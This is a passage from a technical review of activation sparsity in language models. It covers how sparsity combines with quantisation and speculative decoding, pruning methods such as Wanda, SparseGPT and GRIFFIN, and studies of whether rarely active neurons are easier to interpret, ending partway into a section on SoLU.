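A model can use both quantisation and activation sparsity. Liu and colleagues quantised Llama-2-7B to between 8 and 2 bits and then applied TEAL. Perplexity began to rise sharply at a similar sparsity in every version, so quantisation doesn't seem to make the model much less tolerant of sparsity. With 4-bit weights and 50% sparsity, the GPU would fetch only an eighth of the original data. But the team measured only perplexity and left the GPU code for combining the methods to future work. The speedup from sparsity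 would probably be smaller in a quantised model, because the fixed costs would make up more of the remaining time, as they do on GPUs with faster memory.

In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model fetches its weights a third as often. Unlike thresholding, the standard version doesn't change the probabilities of the text the model writes. Speculative decoding also reduces the savings from sparsity, because checking five tokens together is like processing a batch of five. If neurons activate independently on each token, the five tokens together need 97% of the neurons when half are active per token, and 23% when 5% are.

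The strongest argument for designing models to be sparse is that they keep more of their speed advantage when processing several tokens together. A thresholded SiLU model at 50% sparsity loses most of that advantage with only a few tokens, but a model with at most 5% of its neurons active keeps much of it. Models designed to be sparse also lose less quality. The 2-billion-parameter model of Cetin and colleagues scored 0.3 points lower than its dense counterpart, while Llama-3-8B lost 4.7 points with TEAL at 50% sparsity.

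The claim that models designed to be sparse are much faster has less support. The Spark model was 1.64 times as fast as Gemma-2 on a CPU, and Cetin and colleagues' models were about 1.2 times as fast as dense ones on H100s. TEAL reached a 1.8-fold speedup on an A6000 without any training. These numbers are hard to compare because the hardware and batch sizes differ. Luo and colleagues' 4.1-fold speedup comes from comparing two different programs. A fairer test would take a sparse model and a dense one of equal quality, give both 4-bit weights and speculative decoding, and time them on the same GPU at the batch sizes that servers use.

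## What activations say about which weights can be removed

A layer can be 95% sparse on every token and still need nearly all its neurons, because different tokens activate different ones. The table shows a hypothetical layer with 100 neurons, five of them active on each token.

| Token | Active neurons | Neurons used so far |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 4, 17, 38, 62, 90 | 5 |
| "river" | 8, 17, 25, 71, 83 | 9 |
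| "froze" | 2, 17, 44, 59, 96 | 13 |
| "in" | 4, 11, 38, 50, 77 | 16 |
| "January" | 13, 29, 66, 85, 99 | 21 |

The model could skip 95 neurons on any one of these tokens, but it uses 21 neurons over the whole sentence and would use many more over a longer text. Pruning removes weights for every input, so developers need statistics over many tokens, rather than sparsity per token, to decide how many weights to prune.

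### Wanda

Magnitude pruning, the traditional method, ignores activations and removes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which also considers the size of the activation each weight multiplies. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

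where X_j lists the values of input j on every token of a sample text, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Here are two weights that feed the same output:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Its input on four tokens | 0, 6, 0, −8 | 1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Norm of the input | 10 | 2 |
| Wanda's score | 2 | 1 |

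Magnitude pruning would remove weight 1, and Wanda would remove weight 2. Removing a weight changes the output by the weight times its input. The squares of these changes add up to 4 for weight 1 and 1 for weight 2, so Wanda's choice changes the output less. This sum is always the square of the weight's Wanda score.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes Wanda as keeping weights that are large and frequently activated, but Wanda's score also depends on the size of the activations, because it uses the norm of each input. An input that equals 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest has the same norm as an input that equals 1 on all hundred.

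Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. Comparing weights this way also helps Wanda avoid the rescaling problem described earlier. If a neuron's up-projection weights become c times as large, all the scores in that row grow by the same factor and their order stays the same. In the down-projection, the neuron's activation grows by c and its weights shrink by c, so the scores don't change. Magnitude pruning uses only the weights, so it can prune two equivalent versions of the same model differently.

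SparseGPT, an earlier method, also accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. If it ignored these correlations, its score for each weight would be the square of Wanda's. The next table gives average accuracy on seven tasks for LLaMA-2 models with half their weights removed. The original models average 59.7 (7B) and 67.1 (70B). In the 2:4 pattern, at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero, which NVIDIA GPUs can use to multiply faster.

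| Method | 7B, any pattern | 7B, 2:4 | 70B, any pattern | 70B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 51.1 | 45.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| SparseGPT | 56.2 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 63.9 |
| Wanda | 56.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 64.1 |

*Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) raised the activation norm to different powers and found that any use of activations gave lower perplexity than none. It favours the square root, which reduces the influence of unusually large activations. But activation statistics don't make very high sparsity possible. Figures collected in *AWP* (2025) show that pruning with SparseGPT raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.12 to 6.51 at 50% sparsity, 9.58 at 60% and about 100 at 80%.

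### Removing rarely active neurons

A simpler rule is to count how often each neuron fires on a sample text and remove those that fire least. The best evidence for it is Wild and Anderson's masking experiment, in which silencing the neurons that didn't fire on one batch did not measurably change accuracy.

A cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. Luo and colleagues compared how often neurons fire in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The distributions were similar overall, but in the first and last layers they varied with model size.

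SiLU neurons are almost never exactly zero, so their rule must use the size of activations as well as their frequency. The method in the next section does this, and its tests include a fixed selection of the most active neurons.

### A new selection for each prompt

Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, found that tokens in the same text tend to have the same strongly active neurons, while different texts have different ones. Their method, GRIFFIN, selects neurons once per prompt, which puts it between permanent pruning and skipping neurons token by token:

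1. Run the prompt through the full model.
2. Divide each token's intermediate vector z_t by its length, so that all tokens count equally.
3. Score each neuron i by its size across the prompt's tokens:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_t \left(\frac{z_{t,i}}{\lVert z_t\rVert}\right)^2}$$

4. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, usually half of them, and write the whole answer with only those.

The table compares ways of choosing half of the model's neurons for summarising news articles. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

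| Neurons used to write the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Half, chosen for each prompt | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Half, chosen for each batch of 16 prompts | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| Half, the most active over all prompts | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Half, those with the largest weights | 9.7 | 1.5 |

Even a fixed selection based on activations does far better than one based on weights. Making a new selection for each prompt recovers 38% of the remaining loss in Llama and 77% in Gemma. The fixed selection used activations from the test prompts, so a fixed selection based on other text would probably do worse.

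On an L40 GPU, GRIFFIN made Gemma 7B 1.29 times as fast and Llama 2 13B 1.25 times as fast on long outputs. The selected neurons form smaller dense matrices, so the GPU needs no special code. However, the full model has to stay in memory for the next prompt.

Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern of shared neurons in shuffled text and in random tokens, where it was perhaps even more consistent. A text's topic therefore can't fully explain why the neurons are shared, and the neurons that GRIFFIN keeps need not represent what the text is about.

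A selection made from the prompt also becomes outdated as the answer grows. Dong and colleagues found that longer outputs increased the loss and longer prompts reduced it. Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens per answer, and found that both GRIFFIN and Wanda in the 2:4 pattern did badly even on single texts. Important neurons tended to fire again after a gap, typically of about 20 tokens. Kim and colleagues' periodic selection therefore runs the full model for a few tokens in every 20 and then chooses the neurons again. It also keeps each neuron's highest score so far, so that a neuron that has been inactive for a while can stay selected.

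### Weight pruning and activation sparsity at equal levels

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues argue that pruning harms a model more than activation sparsity does, because pruning drops the same weights whatever the input. They report no experiment comparing the two, and the good results of their sparse ReLU models don't show how well a pruned model would perform.

Alanova and colleagues compared zeroing the smallest activations entering each matrix with zeroing the smallest weights in it, both without retraining. The table shows average accuracy on four tasks, where guessing would score about 44%.

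| Model | Original | 50%, activations | 50%, weights | 70%, activations | 70%, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 74.0 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 59.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 72.5 | 70.8 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 45.0 |

At 90% sparsity, both methods reduced all three models to roughly the level of guessing.

These results exaggerate the advantage of activation sparsity, because the weights were pruned by magnitude alone. In Sun and colleagues' tests at 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 8.6 points and Wanda lowered it by 3.5. TEAL lowered the same model's score by 2.2 points at 50%, but on different tasks and with part of each text left dense. Activation sparsity probably still does less damage than good weight pruning, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

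Alanova and colleagues also imposed hardware sparsity patterns on both weights and activations. With the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four values, the average score over four models fell by 24.5% for weights and 9.7% for activations. With 8:16, which keeps eight of every sixteen, it fell by 17.7% and 5.5%. Larger blocks do less damage because they allow more choice about which values to keep. Sixteen values can follow the 8:16 pattern in 12,870 ways, but four 2:4 blocks allow only 1,296.

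The weight patterns have a practical advantage. According to Alanova and colleagues, current commercial hardware directly supports only the 2:4 pattern for weights. A program can also prepare pruned weights in advance, whereas it has to select activations again for every token. The team simulated the activation patterns in software and estimates that sparse operations would have to run more than 1.6 times as fast as dense ones to make up for the extra work.

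### Combining the two

Activation sparsity reduces how many weights the GPU fetches, but not how many it stores, because any weight might be needed for the next token. Pruning reduces both. *DuoGPT* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by pruning half the weights and zeroing half the activations, so the model fetches about a quarter of its weights per token. During pruning, the method runs the model on sample text with sparse activations and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for both the pruned weights and the zeroed activations.

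The losses are still large. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0 to 60.5 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 72.7 to 60.0 for LLaMA-3-8B. But when Wanda chose the weights, restricting LLaMA-2-7B to the 2:4 pattern lowered accuracy more than zeroing half its activations did. The model scored 55.4 with 2:4 weights and all its activations, compared with 59.0 with half its weights removed in any pattern and half its activations zeroed.

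Yin and colleagues also compared methods that fetch the same share of weights. A model that keeps 70% of its weights and 70% of its activations fetches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the original weights, about as many as with 50% activation sparsity alone. On grade-school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3-8B scored 36.8% with this combination and 36.5% with TEAL's activation sparsity alone. The difference is about four questions, so the methods are effectively tied, but the combined model has 26% fewer weights to store. It is unclear whether it would run as fast, because the team hasn't yet written GPU code that fully exploits both kinds of sparsity.

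### Does "rarely active" mean "unimportant"?

Wild and Anderson measured average accuracy, which, as noted earlier, can hide damage to rare inputs. If a neuron fires on a share p of tokens and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by d, the average loss rises by

$$p \times d$$

Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2, which makes the correct token about seven times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0002. Removing 50 such neurons, each firing on different tokens, would raise perplexity by about 1%.

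Benchmarks can fail to detect damage even when it isn't rare. When Llama 2 7B kept only half its neurons, chosen by weight size, it scored 57.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. The full model scored 57.2, yet the reduced model's summaries were very poor, as shown above. The main reason may be that Dong and colleagues ran the full model on all but the last token of each HellaSwag question, so the missing neurons could have little effect on the score.

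Activation sparsity also harms instruction-following more than question answering. In tests by Alanova and colleagues, the 2:4 pattern halved Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score, even with a correction for the lost variance.

Changing the sample text gives more direct evidence that a weight's importance depends on the input. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights. The model scored 40.0 when the sample was C4, a collection of web text, and 58.8 with a balanced sample. Weights that matter little on web text can evidently matter on other tasks. But SparseGPT also uses the sample to adjust the remaining weights, which may explain much of the difference. Wanda uses it only to choose which weights to remove, and its scores varied by just 4.4 points across samples. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, Wanda's scores with C4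 and the balanced sample differed by 13.9 points.

Large but rare activations are another reason not to rely on frequency. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found zeroing these activations severely damages a model's predictions. Wanda's score protects the weights that multiply them, but a count of how often they occur would not.

None of these experiments measures the loss separately on the tokens that activate the removed neurons. A direct test would remove the neurons that fire least often on one text, then measure the loss on the tokens in a much larger and more varied text where those neurons fire in the original model. If the loss rose sharply on those tokens while the average loss hardly changed, the neurons would be rarely active but important.

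## Reading neurons in existing models: labels and interventions

A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand looks easier to understand than one that fires on half of all tokens, because there are fewer cases to explain. To find out what neurons in ordinary dense models do, researchers have labelled them by the text that activates them and altered their activations to see how the output changes. Few of these studies also measured how often the neurons fire.

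### Labels written by people

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron as a pattern detector. They sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of the 160 neurons, they computed the activation at every position in every training sentence and gave the 25 examples with the strongest activations to a graduate student in language processing. The student described any pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25 and classified it as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

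The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. One neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns were more common up to layer 9, and semantic ones from layer 10. But three examples out of 25 is a low threshold for a pattern, only one person labelled each neuron, and nobody labelled randomly chosen texts for comparison. Many of the neurons may also have had no single meaning, since they averaged 3.6 patterns each.

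On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active. The share fell towards layer 10, where semantic patterns also became more common than shallow ones. This comparison between layers doesn't show whether, within a layer, the neurons that were active less often were easier to label.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a property of the text and searched for neurons that detect it. They trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, they could find the neuron that best predicts the property. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which use GELU and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

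In early layers, many neurons almost perfectly separated a compound such as "social security" from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations still identified "social security" almost perfectly, because the three had few other phrases in common. Some neurons in middle layers seemed to have one meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, and hardly changed the loss on other text.

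A neuron can get a good probe score for one feature and still fire mostly on other text. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no missed titles and no false alarms, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. This can happen when titles are rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, and a neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 0.1% of all others. In a test with equal numbers of both, it makes almost no false alarms and has an F1 score of 0.97. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it fires on 950 title tokens and 999 others. The real neuron's other activations turned out to be on section titles, so a slightly broader label would have fitted.

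### Labels written by language models

Labelling by hand is too slow for whole models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated it with GPT-4 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description.
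2. A second copy of GPT-4 reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and larger models.

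Neurons that rarely fire are harder to score this way, because a random sample of texts may contain no activations for a correct description to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random texts and texts with strong activations. This helps, but it gives extra weight to the strong activations that the description was based on.

A stricter test is whether the neuron fires on all texts that fit its description and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied this test to the GPT-2 XL descriptions and found high error rates even for the ones GPT-4 was most confident in. It also found that the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concepts they supposedly represented.

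### Are rarer neurons easier to read?

The most direct evidence from raw neurons comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). The study compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons that fired on the same inputs in every copy. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons. In GPT-2 medium, this difference exceeded the study's cutoff of 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons.

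These "universal" neurons fired less often than other neurons in the same layer. Their inputs to GELU were usually negative but occasionally very large, whereas other neurons' inputs were roughly Gaussian. Most had clear interpretations, such as words beginning with a certain letter, tokens after a comma, or medical text.

The neurons in this small group were both rarely active and readable. But the team interpreted only neurons it had selected for being universal, so the study doesn't show how readable other rarely active neurons are. Many of them could be like the compound-word neurons in the 2023 study, where Gurnee and colleagues took large input weights and strongly negative biases (constants added before the activation function) as signs of superposition in early layers. The universal neurons in the 2024 study also had large weights and strongly negative biases. A negative bias makes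 a neuron fire only when its input matches its weights well, but one pattern or many could produce that match.

A neuron that responds to 1,000 unrelated phrases, each occurring once per million tokens, fires on 0.1% of tokens. If 5% of tokens are French, a neuron that responds to all French and nothing else fires on 5% of tokens. The French neuron fires 50 times as often and is much easier to describe.

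More recent work conflicts on whether sparsity makes components easier to interpret. *From What to How* (2025) found that components that fired more often tended to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparsity helps. Its components came from sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model of images and text, so the result may not apply to neurons in language models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in a model trained with very few active at once got better descriptions than those in a dense model, but this compares different models rather than neurons within one model.

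None of these studies relates firing rate to description quality across all the neurons of an ordinary language model. This would be fairly easy to do with the published GPT-2 XL descriptions and scores, since the only missing step is to measure each neuron's firing rate on a large text sample. The scores would have to come from texts that represent a neuron's whole range of activations, for the reasons below.

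### The threshold changes the label

Both a neuron's firing rate and the accuracy of its label depend on which activations count. The table describes a hypothetical neuron.

| Activation | Share of tokens | What the tokens are |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 0.1% | names of rivers |
| 1 to 5 | 1.9% | other place names |
| 0.1 to 1 | 18% | many kinds of noun |
| Below 0.1 | 80% | everything else |

As the threshold rises, the neuron fires less often and becomes easier to interpret. With a threshold of 5, it fires on 0.1% of tokens and the label "names of rivers" fits every activation. With a threshold of 1, it fires on 2% of tokens and the label fits one activation in 20. With a threshold of 0.1, it fires on 20% of tokens and the label fits one activation in 200.

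The rescaling described earlier can therefore make rarity and readability look related when they are not. If the same neuron had activations a fifth as large and output weights five times as large, it would seem to be a rare and perfectly readable river detector at a threshold of 1. A fair comparison would set the threshold at the same percentile of each neuron's activations.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared two thresholds for counting a neuron as active, without changing the model. The first counted every positive activation, and the second kept only the ten largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. GPT-4o described each neuron, then used the description to judge which of 14 new texts activated it. The table shows results for one middle layer of each model.

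| | Gemma-2-2B, all | Gemma-2-2B, top 10 | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.751 | 0.807 |
| Same, with random weights | 0.679 | not reported | 0.656 | not reported |
| Accuracy of probes using a few neurons | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Variance of the layer's output explained | 100% | 16% | 100% | 24% |

Descriptions fit the largest activations better, but those activations account for only 16% to 24% of the variation in the layer's output. Probes also lost accuracy when activations were discarded, so some of the discarded activations carried usable information.

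The description scores are hard to interpret. Only two of the 14 texts activated the neuron, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 86% of the time, more often than GPT-4o was. A layer with random weights scored almost as high as the trained Gemma layer. Ye and colleagues report no top-10 result for random weights, so the improvement could come partly from the test. Their reported ranges of about ±0.25 are also much wider than the differences between scores.

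One team member also inspected neurons from the Gemma layer without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 14 of 50 raw neurons and in 18 of 50 when only the top ten activations counted. That difference could be due to chance. Sparse autoencoder features did about as well, with a clear pattern in 15 of 50.

### Top activations and the rest of the range

Nearly all these labels start from the text that activates a neuron most strongly, which can mislead even a careful reader. Gurnee and colleagues give an extreme example from a 70-million-parameter model. Of the 20 examples that most strongly activated one neuron in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would have missed the many unrelated phrases that also activated the neuron.

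The concept a neuron appears to represent also depends on the choice of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons whose top examples suggested a single simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. It recommends using several datasets. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

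Weaker activations can have meanings of their own. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with known topics, such as sport, business and technology, in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Their "neurons" are entries of the vectors that pass between layers, so the results may not apply to feed-forward neurons. For a given topic, an entry's values were roughly Gaussian. In the most informative entries, the values for different topics had different averages and overlapped little.

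In one Llama entry, values near the average for technology texts came from articles on computer chips, while the highest values came from articles that mixed technology with business. A label based on the highest values would have shifted towards business.

The team then tried to make the models forget one topic. They either masked whole entries or changed them only when their value fell within

$$[\mu - \tau s,\ \mu + \tau s]$$

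where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for that topic, and τ sets the width of the range. Changing only this range did less damage to other topics, by up to 25 percentage points (14 in Llama). Some of this benefit is to be expected, since the method leaves more activations alone. Still, these entries are almost never zero, and their values carried information about the topic. A unit doesn't have to be sparse to be partly readable.

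### Small circuits made of raw neurons

Labels describe what activates a neuron, whereas interventions test what the neuron does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the correct verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They call such a set a circuit. Their measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect form. To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over a dataset and calculated

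$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that all activations are at their averages. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest, which should bring the result close to 0 if the circuit contains everything relevant.

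Trying all possible sets would take too long, so the team ranked neurons with a method called RelP. It compares a sentence x with a counterpart x′ that needs the other verb form, and gives neuron i the score

$$\big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation, and the second is the effect of a small increase on m. Ordinary gradients are unreliable here because the network is far from linear. When computing the gradient, RelP therefore treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants. A gated neuron with a constant sigmoid s becomes

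$$h = s\,(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$$

Doubling x now quadruples h, so multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the products gives 2h. RelP halves the gradient at this point, so the contributions add up to h. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients, an older method, used ten in these tests.

Circuits of about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and Arora and colleagues counted each one separately at every token. Circuits of entries from the feed-forward layers' output vectors had to be about 100 times as large. The team suggests that neurons do better because the activation function acts on each one separately, whereas each output entry mixes many neurons. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were about as small and faithful as those of neurons. Neurons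 were also competitive in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The task is narrow, however, with simple sentence patterns and 40 test pairs for each. Averaging over such similar sentences can preserve whatever they share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons may carry mainly the difference between singular and plural. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

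### Few active neurons and few neurons that matter

"Sparse" in that paper's title means that few neurons matter for one output, which is different from activation sparsity. The table shows four hypothetical neurons on a plural sentence and its singular version.

| Neuron | Activation, plural | Activation, singular | Effect on m per unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
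| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

At a threshold of 1, neurons 1 and 2 are active on the plural sentence, but neither helps choose the verb, because neuron 1 has the same activation in both sentences and neuron 2 doesn't affect this output. Neuron 3 counts as inactive but accounts for almost all of the difference in the choice of verb.

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows.

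The number of neurons that matter depends on the output. Szatkowski and colleagues measured a critical sparsity of 52% on Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate vector, which leaves around 220,000 neurons per token, over a thousand times as many as the verb circuit. A neuron that doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are" may be essential for predicting the next word or answering a question about chemistry. A small circuit doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the model, because finding the circuit requires running the full model and computing gradients for a chosen output.

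Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may have let models pack in more features without losing sparsity. They didn't count how many neurons were active, so their circuits don't test this idea.

### Reading a circuit

Even when a circuit is small, some of its neurons may not be readable. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons for this question. They then chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital".

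The team tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. The team chose one multiplier per group for these results, so they had several chances to find the expected effect for each group.

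A single neuron from the "say a capital" group was tested more systematically on 50 such questions. Its description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. This is good evidence that a raw neuron can have a readable role in a large model.

The 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions, so they may not represent the other 234 in the Dallas circuit. Even some of the 23 fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". The team acknowledges that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions need to improve.

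### Density and influence in Gemma-2-2B

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, the exploratory forum study mentioned earlier, is a rare study that measured both activity and influence. It compared the Dallas prompt with a San Francisco prompt, whose answer is Sacramento, and ranked neurons by multiplying their change in activation by the gradient. RelP uses the same kind of score, but this study used ordinary gradients.

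In layer 19, one neuron accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the predicted effect. Copying the selected activations in that layer from the San Francisco prompt raised Sacramento's probability from 0.07% to 15.4%, though Austin stayed slightly ahead. Changing as few as five neurons chosen from layers 18 to 25 made Sacramento the top answer. Reversing the sign of the changes reversed the effect in all 12 runs, and changing random neurons had almost no effect.

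The author then compared the 100 highest-ranked neurons with all the neurons in the model.

| Average | Top 100 | All neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens above the threshold | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Peak ratio | 0.718 | 0.672 |
| Height of the peak, in standard deviations | 7.95 | 4.13 |

The influential neurons were slightly more active than average but had sharper peaks. The author found that they often peaked on the same word or grammatical position in different prompts, and suggested that they may be easier to interpret even though they aren't sparse. The author didn't test this with blind ratings or description scores.

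The peak heights are also doubtful. In a prompt of n tokens, no value can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, or 2.8 for the nine-token Dallas prompt. Both averages exceed this limit, so they must come from a different calculation. If that calculation divided the peak by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, a neuron with a high but nearly constant activation would seem to have a tall peak. The peak ratio is safer evidence, but it shows only a small difference.

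The fixed threshold could explain the difference in density, because the ranking includes the size of the change and so may favour neurons with larger activations. The study covers one model, a handful of short prompts and about 20 hours of work, and its author calls the results exploratory. A few dozen tokens about American cities are also too small a sample to estimate how often a neuron fires in ordinary text.

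## Training for sparsity and checking whether models become easier to read

Researchers can test whether sparsity makes a model easier to read by training models that differ in sparsity and comparing their neurons or circuits. Measuring the sparsity of an ordinary model can't answer this question, because even an image classifier trained on random labels becomes sparse.

### Softmax Linear Units

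An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained language models in which a function called SoLU took the place of GELU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

GELU acts on each neuron separately, whereas under SoLU a large value in one neuron shrinks the values of all the others. A feature represented by a single neuron keeps most of its size, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes much smaller. Training therefore favors giving features their own neurons.

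Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The fix was to follow SoLU with LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With both changes, models ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed about as well as the GELU versions.

Three members of the team then rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 texts that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% with GELU to about 60% with SoLU. With 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but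 no SoLU scored about halfway between the GELU and SoLU models, so SoLU isn't responsible for the whole gain.

The ratings used activations from before LayerNorm, but the next matrix receives LayerNorm's output. The table shows how LayerNorm, without its learned gains, changes three vectors.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
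| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.37, 0, 0.37, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

In the last row, the activations of 0.37 are about a tenth of the 3.79 in the first row, so a reader would probably ignore them. LayerNorm enlarges them to 1, which is more than half of the first row's value after LayerNorm, 1.73. A model can therefore store information in small activations that LayerNorm later enlarges.

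Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did this. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found unrelated text much more often among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but the recovery in performance fits the same explanation. The team later became more pessimistic about its rating method, because the strongest examples show only what a neuron means when it is strongly active. Training that favours clear strong activations could improve the ratings while leaving the weak activations as mixed as before.

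### Two features in one neuron

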